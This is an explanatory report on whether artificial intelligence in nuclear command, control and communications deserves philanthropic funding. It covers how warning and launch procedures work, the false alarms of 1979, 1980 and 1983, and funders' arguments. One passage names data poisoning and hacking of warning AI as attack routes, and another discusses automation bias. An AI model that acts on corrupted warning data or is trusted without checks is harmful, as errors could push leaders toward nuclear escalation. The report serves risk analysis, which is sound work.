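# Artificial intelligence in nuclear command and control as a philanthropic funding priority

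## How nuclear warning and command work, and where AI could enter

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, consists of the sensors, people, procedures and links through which a state detects an attack, decides how to respond and transmits orders to its nuclear forces. Between 2023 and 2025, a small group of grantmakers began to treat artificial intelligence in these systems as a danger that deserved its own funding. They included Longview Philanthropy and Founders Pledge, which both advise donors, and Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation. Longview is the partner behind *AI and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank that is studying whether AI in NC3 would make relations between nuclear powers more or less stable. Other people think AI could make nuclear command safer, or that the same money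 would do more good against other nuclear dangers. Choosing between these views requires some knowledge of how the systems work, how they have failed, and where AI could change them.

The American system is the best documented. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) cites an estimate that it consists of more than 200 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, most of which serve conventional as well as nuclear missions. Much of the equipment dates from the Cold War. The United States is now replacing it, which is one reason the question of using AI has come up.

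### From detection to launch

If another state fires intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) at the United States, they take about thirty minutes to arrive. Satellites with infrared sensors detect the heat of the rocket engines almost at once. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes what happens next. Ground stations process the signal and send it to NORAD, the joint US–Canadian warning command in Colorado; Strategic Command in Nebraska, which runs the nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Teams at NORAD and Strategic Command tell their commanders how confident they are that an attack is under way. If confidence is high, especially when the country is already in a crisis, the warning can reach the president within minutes of the launch.

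Five large ground radars, in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts, can detect ICBMs in mid-flight roughly ten minutes after launch and estimate where they will land.

Waiting for the radars takes a third of the flight time, but the delay is accepted because infrared sensors so often pick up things that are not attacks. US Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) explained in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that the satellites must be sensitive enough to miss no launch, and that other heat sources in the atmosphere and on the ground can resemble one. In 1979 duty officers held 1,544 routine conferences on events that were neither threatening nor ambiguous, and 78 more on detections that might have threatened North America. Radar works differently, tracking a solid object by its echo. Solar glare can look like a rocket plume to an infrared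 sensor, but it gives no such echo. The Moon does give an echo, which set off an American warning radar in Greenland in 1960, as the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) recounts, but it has no rocket plume for an infrared sensor to detect.

American officers call the requirement for both kinds of evidence "dual phenomenology". As an illustration, if each kind of sensor gave a false report in one hour out of a thousand, and the errors were independent, both would do so in the same hour only once in a million hours. A fault in equipment that handles both streams of data would remove this protection against false alarms.

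It is less clear how strictly the rule binds. Saltini and colleagues write that the American system triggers an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems detect a threat. In Knight-Boyle's account, however, officials could bring in the president on the satellite data, and the president could order a launch before the radars had reported. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes 2026) quotes a 2011 instruction in which Strategic Command accepted that its staff could adjust the rate of anomalous reports but never bring it to zero. The same satellites also watch for shorter-range missiles aimed at troops abroad, and for those missiles commanders knowingly accepted more false reports in exchange for speed.

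If the threat persists, the president joins an emergency conference with the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other military advisers. The head of Strategic Command explains the options for retaliation. The advisers can only advise, and only the president can authorize a launch (Congressional Research Service, 2024). A military aide who is always nearby carries a briefcase with a short list of prepared strikes. The president picks one and proves his or her identity with a code. The Pentagon command center then takes roughly a minute to turn the decision into an encrypted message of about 150 characters. Land-based missiles can leave their silos as little as two minutes after the crews receive the order, and submarines need about fifteen. Five two-person crews control each squadron of fifty land-based missiles, and the votes of two crews are enough to fire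 them. Nobody can recall or disarm a missile in flight.

Knight-Boyle reports an expert estimate that less than ten minutes would be left for the decision itself, while Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, allows two or three at best. Radar confirmation uses ten of the thirty minutes. Analysts at RAND, a research organization, estimated in 1975 that American ICBMs would reach high altitude about seven minutes after a presidential decision, according to a document that the National Security Archive (2019) published. That leaves thirteen minutes to assess the attack, find and brief the president, and make the decision. An attack from submarines would leave less time, because their missiles can have shorter flights and could destroy many of the radars and command posts early on.

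### Launch under attack

This haste serves one option, launch under attack, which means firing missiles after warning of an incoming strike but before it lands. American planners wrote it into their war plans under Presidents Carter and Reagan. The rationale is that silos cannot move, so an attacker can target them in advance, and a president who waits may lose the missiles inside.

The option makes warning errors dangerous because it puts a deadline on correcting them. Most false alarms collapse as more data come in, and whether anything explodes settles the question. But a president who means to use the silo-based missiles before they are hit has to decide before then, so an error that lasts fifteen minutes is more dangerous than one that lasts five. No rule obliges the president to launch. He or she can wait for the attack to land and still retaliate with second-strike forces, the weapons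 able to survive a first attack, such as those on submarines at sea. Even so, Knight-Boyle argues that the vulnerable silos encourage a use-it-or-lose-it mindset.

The Soviet Union used a different procedure, which Podvig (2025) describes in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* as having two stages. On a validated alarm, the political and military leaders would confer and could issue a "preliminary command". This connected the channels for a launch order, which in peacetime are physically unable to carry one. The General Staff would then normally wait for nuclear detonations on Soviet soil before anyone ordered a launch, largely because the Soviet Union had no radars far enough forward to add useful minutes of warning. In the 1980s, Soviet planners moved toward a "launch from under attack", which meant firing after the first warheads had exploded but while the strike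 was still arriving. Since 2020, Russian doctrine has listed reliable data on a missile launch as grounds for nuclear use, though Podvig thinks the basic procedure has probably stayed the same. China is developing a posture closer to the American one, with radars and satellites meant to allow a counterstrike before the first warhead explodes. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* warns that this brings the same exposure to false signals.

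### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

Shortly before nine in the morning on November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and a backup command post in Maryland showed a massive Soviet strike. Senior officers immediately convened a conference, and the crews of land-based missiles received a preliminary warning, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. The cause was test software simulating an attack, which had somehow crossed into the live warning display. Press reports blamed a staff member who loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive considers that a distortion, and NORAD's own commander later conceded that the precise failure could not be reproduced. The scare ended after a check with the radar sites, which had detected no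 attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* adds that tensions with Moscow were low, so some officers doubted the warning from the start.

A faulty computer chip worth less than fifty cents caused the false alarms of June 1980. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were open. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles. On June 3, at about 2:25 a.m., the chip began turning some of the zeros into 2s. The display at Strategic Air Command, which then controlled the bombers and ICBMs, showed two submarine-launched missiles and, eighteen seconds later, 200. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a minute-by-minute reconstruction from declassified records, reports that bomber crews were running to their aircraft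 to start the engines two minutes into the alarm. An airborne command post took off in the Pacific. The alert ended after 33 minutes.

Hart and Goldwater found that officers recognized the error because the sensors' own data showed no missiles, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different command posts had different numbers on their screens. On June 6, the fault recurred while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and Strategic Air Command sent its crews to the bombers again. NORAD then changed the format of the test message and gave its staff their first display of what it was sending to the other posts.

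Sources disagree about whether one famous false alarm happened in 1979 or 1980. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, received a call at three in the morning reporting 2,200 Soviet missiles, and was a minute from telephoning the president when another call canceled the warning. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979. Kimball (2019) dates it to June 3, 1980, which fits the hour of the call better.

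Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, the computer at a bunker south of Moscow reported that Soviet satellites had detected an American missile launch, then four more. Tensions were high at the time, as the United States was preparing to deploy new missiles in Europe (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*). The officer in command, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, reported the alarm as false. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he distrusted the satellite system. Ground radar, which should have picked up the missiles some minutes later, showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today. Petrov's report stopped the error near the bottom of the chain of command, in a year when his superiors had reason to be nervous. The popular claim that he averted a nuclear war is doubtful, because the Soviet practice was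 to wait for detonations before responding.

During the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, the sensors worked. The errors arose in computers and communications equipment that handled the processed results, so a second kind of sensor could not prevent an alarm. The second sensor helped only because officers could compare the warning with the original data.

### Perimeter

A government that waits for detonations before retaliating also risks losing everyone who can order a launch in the first explosions. Soviet engineers built Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, for that case. In Podvig's account, the leaders would start the process with a preliminary command authorizing a reserve command post to act under set conditions. The post had to confirm nuclear explosions and establish that both the leaders and the General Staff's central command post were gone. It could then fire special command missiles,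 which would transmit launch orders directly to the silos, bypassing every level in between.

According to the nuclear command specialist Bruce Blair (1993), American intelligence tracked a test of the Soviet Perimeter system on November 13, 1984, in which the Soviets fired two missiles forty minutes apart. The system went on duty the next year. Blair wrote that it allowed thousands of warheads to be launched automatically once the top commanders were dead. Other accounts leave the last step to people. A West Hawaii Today (2012) article on Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on Perimeter, describes a handful of duty officers in deep spherical bunkers who might have had to make the decision. Podvig's evidence from Soviet documents largely settles the question. Officials in the 1980s did discuss a fully automatic mode, which they would switch on in a crisis and announce to the adversary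 as a deterrent, but the idea lacked support among the leadership and the system never ran that way. How much freedom the officers in the bunker had to refuse remains unknown.

### What kind of AI, and where

Computers already handle most of the sequence described above, so "AI in NC3" can mean several quite different additions.

Older automation follows rules that engineers wrote. If a heat signature or trajectory passes a preset threshold, the system generates an alert. Other programs calculate impact points, or assemble the coded launch message once a person has decided to launch. Engineers can in principle trace any output back to a rule or a broken part, though in 1980 this took them days.

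A machine-learning program derives its own patterns from examples. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, mentions software that the defense contractor Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024, which uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile. The quality of the examples limits how well such programs work. No country has ever been attacked with nuclear missiles, so the training data have to come from tests, other launches and simulations.

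Language models are machine-learning systems trained to predict text. They can answer questions, write analysis and act as agents that carry out a series of steps. They are better suited to working with reports and plans than with raw radar data. American nuclear weapons laboratories have already been testing them. A fluent paragraph from a language model is harder to check than a number on a display, because the reader cannot see what evidence it is based on.

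A human is "in the loop" for a given action if the system cannot take that action without a person's approval. Governments that promise human control usually mean the launch decision, which a person can make even if software prepares everything he or she knows about the situation. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgment or contrary evidence. The bomber alert of June 3, 1980, looks like a case of it, since the alert followed the processed display rather than sensor data that showed no attack. It is not a clear case, though, because the duty officer had instructions to alert the crews on any indication of an attack.

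AI could enter at four points, and warning is the most obvious. Software could filter out false missile tracks, compare a suspicious heat signature with those of known missiles, or detect a malfunctioning sensor. It could also merge satellite, radar and intelligence data into a single assessment. Unlike a filter for one sensor, a program that merges the data would sit downstream of all the sources, which is where the errors of 1979 and 1980 arose. Officers could still catch a mistake by checking the separate sensors, if the new system keeps those feeds visible and leaves time to read them. Agahi distinguishes detecting a launch from judging whether it is a genuine threat, which depends on political and military context that a program may lack.

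The next stage is decision support, in which software sorts information, assesses threats or proposes options for a human who decides. Existing programs compute trajectories and let commanders run "what-if" scenarios. Saltini and colleagues expect AI versions to recommend courses of action within moments and to keep re-ranking strike options as intelligence changes. Planners at Strategic Command can currently build a small new strike plan fairly quickly in a crisis, but they would not have time for a large one, partly because lawyers must review it. Faster software could give a president more time or more choices. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that works for the Pentagon, lists better tools for presenting information among the ways to relieve pressure on a president. But faster software could also lead everyone to expect a faster answer.

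AI could help transmit orders by routing messages around jammed or destroyed links, so that an authentic order, including an order to stop, still arrives. More drastically, it could take over the role of the officers in Perimeter's bunker. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) notes that some American writers want the United States to have its own dead-hand system.

The fourth point is outside NC3, in systems that feed it or threaten it. Intelligence agencies can use AI to interpret an adversary's troop movements, and their conclusions affect how officers read an ambiguous radar track. Armed forces already use AI to pick conventional targets, as the United States did against Iran in 2026. Many satellites and command posts serve both nuclear and conventional forces, so a conventional strike on one of them could look like the start of a nuclear attack. That is a standard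 route to inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict moves toward nuclear use without either side intending it. Better targeting could also weaken second-strike forces. In one Soviet document that Podvig cites, only about 15 percent of mobile missile launchers were assumed to survive an attack, enough to destroy 80 targets in the United States. If AI helped an attacker find more of the launchers, a government relying on them would have less reason to wait for proof of an attack before launching, even if its own command system contained no AI.

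## The grantmakers' case for funding this work

Founders Pledge and Longview came to AI in nuclear command through a general method for comparing problems. A donor who uses it asks how much harm a problem could do (scale), how little money and effort it receives for its size (neglectedness), how much of it more money could solve (tractability), and what would have happened without the grant (counterfactual impact). Christian Ruhl (2023) applied the method to nuclear weapons in Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, a guide for donors.

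### The funders' test

Ruhl's main point about scale is that nuclear wars differ enormously in size. If a nuclear terrorist attack would kill 100,000 people and an all-out war between the United States and Russia would kill a billion, then work that prevents the war is worth 10,000 times as much, other things equal. Deaths may also rise faster than the number of weapons. Two Hiroshima-sized explosions would kill about twice as many people as one, but a hundred could kill a thousand times as many, because smoke from burning cities might cool the climate and ruin harvests. Ruhl regards the climate science as very uncertain, but thinks the conclusion would hold even if the published death tolls were double the true figures. Ruhl therefore argues that donors should concentrate on the great powers. Combining published estimates, Ruhl puts the chance of a nuclear war of any size at about 1 percent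 a year, and cites a range from 0.1 to 10 percent.

AI in nuclear warning and command meets this criterion well, because the countries that keep large arsenals ready to fire on warning are also the ones whose mistakes could start the largest wars.

The topic also does well on neglectedness. Ruhl put all philanthropic spending on nuclear security at about $30 million a year after the MacArthur Foundation, the largest donor, left the field. On the *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* page of the donation platform Giving What We Can, Longview estimated that nuclear risk receives 0.005 percent of philanthropy. Governments spend billions on these systems, but little of that money pays for outside criticism of them. Ruhl adds that neglect counts in a topic's favor only if others ignore it for bad reasons. In this case the reason may be a lack of skills. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Institute for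 Security and Technology, Inc* page, which explains a December 2025 grant, states that most nuclear experts outside government lack the technical fluency to assess how AI will affect deterrence and escalation.

Tractability is the weak part of the case. Ruhl writes that funders often do not know what would work best and have no way of finding out. The guide therefore favors strategies that few others fund, work that might influence the great powers, and advocacy that could redirect government budgets. This approach is reasonable under uncertainty but lenient, since a topic can score well merely because nobody has tried it. Benjamin Todd, who urged donors to support Longview's nuclear fund in *Here's the funding gap that gets me the most emotionally worked up*, also said it was unclear how tractable policy work in this area is.

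The argument that a new funder would make a difference depends on timing. When Longview Philanthropy announced its nuclear program in 2022, it reasoned that MacArthur's exit would leave capable people without support and that a shrinking field would be easier to refocus on the worst wars. A new funder could then claim credit for work that would otherwise have stopped.

### What the funders argued, and when

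Longview's 2022 announcement did not mention AI, but in December 2019 Carnegie had already paid for research on how AI, cyberwarfare, drones and hypersonic missiles might increase the risk of nuclear use (Ford 2019, *Eight Grants to Address Emerging Threats in Nuclear Security*). So the concern is older than the wave of interest that followed ChatGPT.

In 2022, Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report* described the risks of AI-enabled warfare as "under-studied and under-funded". It included early warning and decision support among the applications that could make nuclear relations less stable. Ruhl adopted this argument a year later. The most specific concern in the guide is "strategic warning", software that predicts an attack before it begins rather than detecting missiles already in flight. The Soviet Union tried something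 similar in the 1980s with a program called RYaN, which added up supposed signs of a coming Western attack, such as the amount of blood in blood banks and the whereabouts of leaders. A modern version would have no surprise nuclear attacks to learn from, so it might give false warnings.

But Ruhl also acknowledges that well-managed AI could improve threat assessment and allow more time for decisions. The guide's main recommendation is to fund "right of boom" work, which aims to keep a nuclear war small after the first weapon has exploded. By Ruhl's count, such work received at most a thirtieth of nuclear philanthropy. A donor who followed the guide could fund research on AI in NC3, but would probably fund right-of-boom work first.

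Longview's earlier fund statement, which is undated but says US–Russian arms treaties have "ended or been suspended", gives AI a modest role. It predicts a "digital fog of war" in which leaders under pressure may believe their only option is to act first, but adds that technological change is not inherently destabilizing. Longview made a firmer commitment in November 2024, when it backed the Institute for Security and Technology's project on AI and NC3. In the institute's *IST Launching New Initiative with Support from Longview Philanthropy* (2024), Longview program officer Matthew Gentzel called for attention to specific applications that could "undermine or enhance" nuclear command. Carl Robichaud, who directs the program, welcomed the project's emphasis on concrete steps over "familiar appeals for more research and confidence-building".

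In January 2025, Carnegie Corporation of New York invited proposals on AI, space, cyber and quantum technologies to learn how they "could increase or reduce the risks of nuclear crises" (*$3.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers*, 2025). In the same announcement, program officer James McKeon said advanced technologies are already "complicating and increasing the risks of nuclear conflict", although the grantees were supposed to investigate whether they increase or reduce those risks. In April 2025, Carnegie, Founders Pledge, Longview and other donors formed a consortium to make nuclear grants together. Carnegie's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025) lists AI and the security of outer space as examples of the technologies the consortium planned to explore.

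The Future of Life Institute takes a harder line. It is mainly an advocacy group, best known for a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in advanced AI development, but it also makes grants. Its November 2023 policy brief, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Chaudhry and Klein, 2023), urged the United States to prohibit AI, or place extremely strict limits on it, in the highest-risk areas of military decision-making. In 2024 the institute funded work on AI and global risk at the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group. In the federation's announcement, *FAS Receives $1.5 Million Grant on The Artificial Intelligence / Global Risk Nexus* (2024), the institute's president, Max Tegmark, explained that as AI systems grow more powerful "unchecked", so does the risk of devastating misuse and accidents.

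The Global Challenges Foundation, which joined the consortium later, has made the strongest claim about the issue's priority. Its *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) calls the integration of AI into NC3 the most serious long-term risk of military AI. Longview's and Carnegie's calls for research are more cautious and leave open whether some uses would help.

### False and corrupted warning

AI could contribute to nuclear escalation in several ways, which need different remedies. The research chapter *Military Artificial Intelligence as Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* distinguishes six, based on whether a state uses AI in, around or against nuclear systems. The funders' writings mostly describe five.

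False warning is the most familiar risk. Chaudhry and Klein expect AI to make more errors in NC3 than elsewhere because there is so little relevant data. The only two nuclear attacks were in 1945, in a very different military world. The Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025), a brief written with the Indian think tank Strategic Foresight Group, describes how a system can keep running but produce results that nobody can explain when conditions differ from its training data. That failure would be harder to notice than the broken chip of June 1980, which produced numbers that made no sense to the officers on duty.

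An enemy could also cause the error. Chaudhry and Klein describe "data poisoning", in which an attacker alters the examples a system learns from so that it later misbehaves. Attackers could also hack into the network or circulate a fabricated video of a leader announcing a strike. Chaudhry and Klein argue that missile flight times are too short to check whether such a video is authentic. This seems less convincing, since a video would not make missiles appear on a radar screen, though it could change how officers interpret an ambiguous track.

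### Why a good detector can still be wrong

An example with invented numbers illustrates how hard it is to warn of something that almost never happens. Suppose that a real attack has a one-in-ten-million chance on a given day. A detector catches 99.9 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm once in 100,000 days. Over ten million days, or about 27,000 years, one would expect a single attack and 100 false alarms. When the alarm sounds, then, the chance that it is real is about one in 101:

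(0.999 × 0.0000001) ÷ (0.999 × 0.0000001 + 0.00001) ≈ 0.0099, or 1 percent.

The detector is very accurate by ordinary standards. Attacks are just so rare that false alarms greatly outnumber them.

If a second sensor is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first's, both will give a false alarm on the same day only once in ten billion days. An attack reported by both is therefore almost certainly real. If the second sensor detects nothing, the first sensor's alarm is almost certainly false. Officers dismissed the 1979 warning on this basis after checking with the radar sites.

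Suppose instead that one AI model combines both feeds into an assessment. Once in a million days, the model misreads both feeds as showing an attack. That makes it ten times more reliable than either sensor, but a single error now affects both readings.

| Evidence | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|
| One sensor reports an attack | 1% |
| Two independent sensors report it | 99.9% |
| One sensor reports it and the other detects nothing | 0.001% |
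| Both report it, but through the shared model | 9% |
| One sensor reports it, in a crisis when the daily chance of attack is one in 10,000 | 91% |

With the shared model, the officers still see two agreeing reports and may still feel 99.9 percent sure, when they should be only 9 percent sure. Better sensors would barely help, because the model now causes nearly all the double false alarms. To justify about 99 percent confidence again, engineers would have to make the shared error rarer than once in a billion days. No operating record could confirm that, and simulated tests could confirm it only if the simulations resembled a real attack.

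The last row of the table matters because leaders decide for themselves how likely an attack is. If they believe an attack is a thousand times likelier than it is, an alarm with a 1 percent chance of being real will seem to have a 91 percent chance. The officers who doubted the warning of November 1979 did so in a calm period and might not have doubted it in a crisis.

None of this is unique to AI, since the shared computers that failed in 1979 and 1980 contained no machine learning. The argument for special concern is that AI makes merging the feeds more attractive and inspecting the result harder. The Future of Life Institute and its coauthors propose a fairly modest remedy: wherever AI detects threats, officers should have another source of input to compare with the AI's output. The institute's *Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)* (2023),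 a review of earlier proposals, adds that no launch decision should depend on a single source of information and that researchers should study backup algorithms that do the same task but learn from different data.

### Less time, and more trust in the machine

The Global Challenges Foundation argues that armed forces that process information faster push their adversaries to do the same, and that this race leaves less time for human judgment when it matters most. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 brief argues more carefully that a country that is faster than its rival gains time for good decisions, because its leader has longer to think about an analysis when software finishes it sooner than a human analyst would. But if both sides pursue speed, the advantage disappears, and both may have to leave more decisions to machines.

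In a missile attack, the flight time sets the deadline, so faster analysis by AI could give leaders more time to decide. The fear that AI will shorten decision time is more plausible for the conventional war that might come first, where faster planning allows faster strikes and the other side has to respond. Chaudhry and Klein describe how this could lead to nuclear use. Commanders who expect an enemy to act at machine speed defer to their own machines, have less time to communicate, and see more reason to strike first.

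The same paper says people would be unlikely to contradict an AI system that reported a nuclear launch, whether or not it was right. Its evidence is thin. It refers to unnamed studies and cites a BBC article on the wider problem of misplaced trust in machines. Ruhl reaches a similar conclusion from history. If the world has had many close calls, even a slight change in how officers treat an alarm could matter, and automation bias might push one of these cases "over the edge". Ruhl also admits that few of the famous close calls may have been truly close, in which case the change would matter less.

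The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group, imagines Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who dismissed the alarm of 1983, working with a modern decision-support system. In its scenario, Petrov might have faced dozens of simultaneous high-confidence alerts, each requiring a response, instead of one alarm that he had time to doubt. This is conjecture, and it is as easy to imagine software that compared the satellite warning with the empty radar screens and advised him to ignore the warning.

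A promise to keep a human in the loop for the launch would not remove the problem, as the 2025 brief points out, because the officials who inform the leader could still rely on AI. Chaudhry and Klein therefore want meaningful human control at every step, which is much more demanding than requiring a human to authorize the launch.

### Missiles that AI might find, and software that rivals cannot see

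If a rival's AI could find a government's mobile missile launchers, that government might disperse them earlier, build more, or launch missiles from them before they could be destroyed. Chaudhry and Klein argue that imagined progress in AI could have some of the same effects, since a government acts on what it believes its rival can do.

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 brief applies this mainly to China, on the grounds that the United States, France, Russia and Britain rely much more on submarines. Russia also has mobile launchers, though, so the contrast is less sharp than the brief suggests. The brief also leaves open whether any breakthrough in tracking would come from AI or from related technologies such as quantum imaging. Carnegie is treating the question as unsettled, and in 2025 it funded a study of how well new technologies can track mobile missiles and submarines (Federation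 of American Scientists, *FAS Receives $500k Grant On Emerging Disruptive Technologies*, 2025).

A ban on AI in NC3 would not reduce this danger, because the tracking software would belong to an adversary's intelligence service. Gentzel seems to share the broader view. His MATS page, *Matthew Gentzel*, describes research projects he supervises in a training program and lists four sources of escalation risk: how states perceive AI capability, AI-enabled targeting, AI-enabled manipulation of decisions, and AI in nuclear command. Only the last necessarily involves NC3.

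Governments may also misread how much a rival has automated. The information is secret, and the 2025 brief warns that officials will guess wrong. Even if neither side has automated anything, one government may believe that its adversary's forces will respond automatically to certain signals. It may then see an ordinary alert as the first step of a launch that nobody can stop, and raise its own readiness. The adversary may see this and do the same.

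Chaudhry and Klein worry about a related process they call "artificial escalation", in which both sides do use AI. One side's system detects a military movement and recommends a precaution, the other side's system interprets the precaution as a threat, and each round produces a stronger recommendation. People remain formally in charge but accept the advice because they expect the enemy to be doing the same. This scenario is probably the most speculative part of the case. The brief cites no real example and refers readers to a short film in which the institute dramatized the idea.

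One possible remedy for these misreadings is for countries to promise each other that only humans will authorize the use of nuclear weapons. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 review quotes the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an official American advisory body, which accepted that nobody could verify such a commitment. The commission thought it could still help, because countries that trust others not to build risky command systems have less incentive to build their own. But it is unclear how countries would develop that trust without verification.

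### How a small grant could affect a large system

Philanthropic funders hope to influence the people who can buy warning systems or order their redesign, since they cannot do either themselves. The 2026 version of Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* page observes that a small circle of decision-makers and their advisers shapes nuclear policy. It lists three ways to reach them: research that puts finished proposals "on the shelf for when political windows open", unofficial dialogues that continue when diplomacy has stalled, and training for experts who may later work in government. Dialogues can be Track 1.5, with some officials taking part, or Track 2, with none.

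Ruhl's example of how this can succeed comes from the collapse of the Soviet Union, when U.S. officials feared losing track of Soviet nuclear weapons. Carnegie and MacArthur paid for a Harvard study of how to control the arsenal, led by Ash Carter, later secretary of defense. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar were already considering legislation, and Carter's report and advice probably sped it up. The Nunn–Lugar Act of 1991 provided $500 million, and by 2005 the United States had spent more than $5 billion on the effort, which helped eliminate over 7,500 warheads. Ruhl assumes that the foundations spent $10 million and deserve a tenth of the credit. On those assumptions, every $1 million from the foundations led to about $50 million of government spending and the destruction of about 75 warheads.

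The tenth is a guess, as Ruhl acknowledges. The example is a famous success, and a fair estimate of the return on such grants would also include the reports that nobody in government used. Still, it shows why the funders care so much about being early. Carter's study was useful because it was available when Congress suddenly needed a plan.

The funders see a comparable opening in nuclear modernization. McKeon notes that nearly all nine nuclear-armed states are running intensive modernization programs, and the United States is replacing much of its command equipment. Engineers can still decide whether officers will see separate sensor feeds, how a program will display its uncertainty, and who will test it. These choices will presumably be more expensive to change once the equipment is in service. Chaudhry and Klein recommend strict procurement standards, with audits and stress tests before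 the military buys a system. According to the 2025 brief, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council are internally unclear about how they might integrate AI, so outside advice could reach them before they settle their official positions. Experts convened by the Federation of American Scientists in February 2026 also found significant room for policy to reduce the risks, according to the federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026).

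Secrecy makes this work harder. Ruhl concedes that classification prevents most outside organizations from fully understanding war planning, and the same must be true of the software. A researcher can write a sensible rule, such as keeping two warning feeds separate, without knowing whether a contractor has already merged them. This is one reason to train people who could later hold security clearances, though the training may take years to affect a procurement decision.

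The funders' most tangible claim of success so far comes from dialogues. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Matt Lerner, who heads research at Founders Pledge, writes in *What happens when war gets automated?* that the organization was proud to have funded US–China talks on AI that "preceded" the statement, which he calls the product of years of patient work. The order of events fits that account, but it does not establish whether the two presidents would have made the same statement without the talks.

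## The case that AI could make nuclear command safer or deterrence stronger

Most people who see benefits in using AI in nuclear command do not want it to decide on a launch. Some expect it to prevent errors by catching false warnings and giving leaders more time. Others want software that helps planners predict how an enemy would react to an attack. But a few American writers propose a system that would retaliate automatically. These proposals have little in common apart from AI, and a good argument for one may not support the others.

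### Catching errors and gaining time

AI could make a nuclear crisis safer by connecting pieces of intelligence that a government already has. In 1962, American intelligence photographed the *Aleksandrovsk*, a Soviet cargo ship, loading at a naval base where the Soviets stored nuclear warheads, and later photographed it unloading in Cuba. Analysts connected the pictures only in January 1963, after the missile crisis was over. During the crisis, as O'Brien (2019) recounts in *Whither Skynet?*, American commanders were planning to bomb and invade the island. O'Brien opposes automatic launch but thinks software that made such connections immediately would be invaluable in a crisis, partly because good intelligence reassures leaders that nobody is about to attack them.

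Missile warning has a much tighter deadline. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) suggests that software that recognizes a launch sooner could give a leader more time to deliberate. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) argues that longer decision times could greatly reduce the risk of inadvertent escalation. If a president has only two or three minutes to decide, as Lewis estimates, cutting two minutes from the assessment would nearly double that time. But staff who finish the assessment early may use the extra minutes for more briefing instead of leaving them for the president's decision. Horowitz also points out that tired, angry or badly trained people make mistakes, so a fair test would compare the software with an average duty officer rather than with Petrov.

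AI could also check the warning system itself. In 1979 and 1980 the sensors were working but the displays were wrong, so a program that constantly compared the two could have caught the mismatch within seconds. Lin (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons: A Commonsense Approach to Understanding Costs and Benefits* that an AI system combining all the warning data in 1979 would almost certainly have classified the attack as real, because a realistic training tape supplies everything a real attack would. That is true of a program that receives only the corrupted data, but the radar sites still had their own readings. Much therefore depends on which data the software receives, and a program that audits the warning chain seems safer than one that combines everything into a single assessment. But an ordinary rule could also flag two screens that disagree, and NORAD fixed the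 1980 weakness with a new message format and an extra display.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, Depp and Scharre (2024) think AI could improve early warning and make second-strike forces more resilient if armed forces design the human role carefully. Like the Future of Life Institute, they raise the idea of a second, independent AI system trained on different data. This would help if one model misread both sensors and the other did not. But both models might make the same mistake, because the people who simulate attacks for them may share the same assumptions about how an enemy would strike.

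Depp and Scharre also consider how a program words its reports. A program that detects a missile being fueled could report "fueling" or "preparing to launch", and an analyst who sees "fueling" is more likely to look for other explanations. Petrov's bunker, by contrast, had a siren and a large red screen that flashed "launch" and "missile strike", according to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019). These attracted attention but could also make an operator more likely to trust the machine. Even a good program can make its users perform worse. Horowitz cites experiments by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people monitoring a task with a very reliable but imperfect aid did worse than people with no aid.

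AI can search NC3 software for flaws before an attacker finds them, and fixing them would make it harder for an enemy to corrupt warning data. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp 2026) mentions cybersecurity as an area where the Pentagon is still making progress. Attackers have similar tools, however, and *Nuclear Weapons and the Militarization of AI* (Tamburrini 2023) counts AI-enhanced cyberattacks on nuclear command among the new dangers. Defenders can study their own code at leisure, but they also have to repair it in systems that are often decades old.

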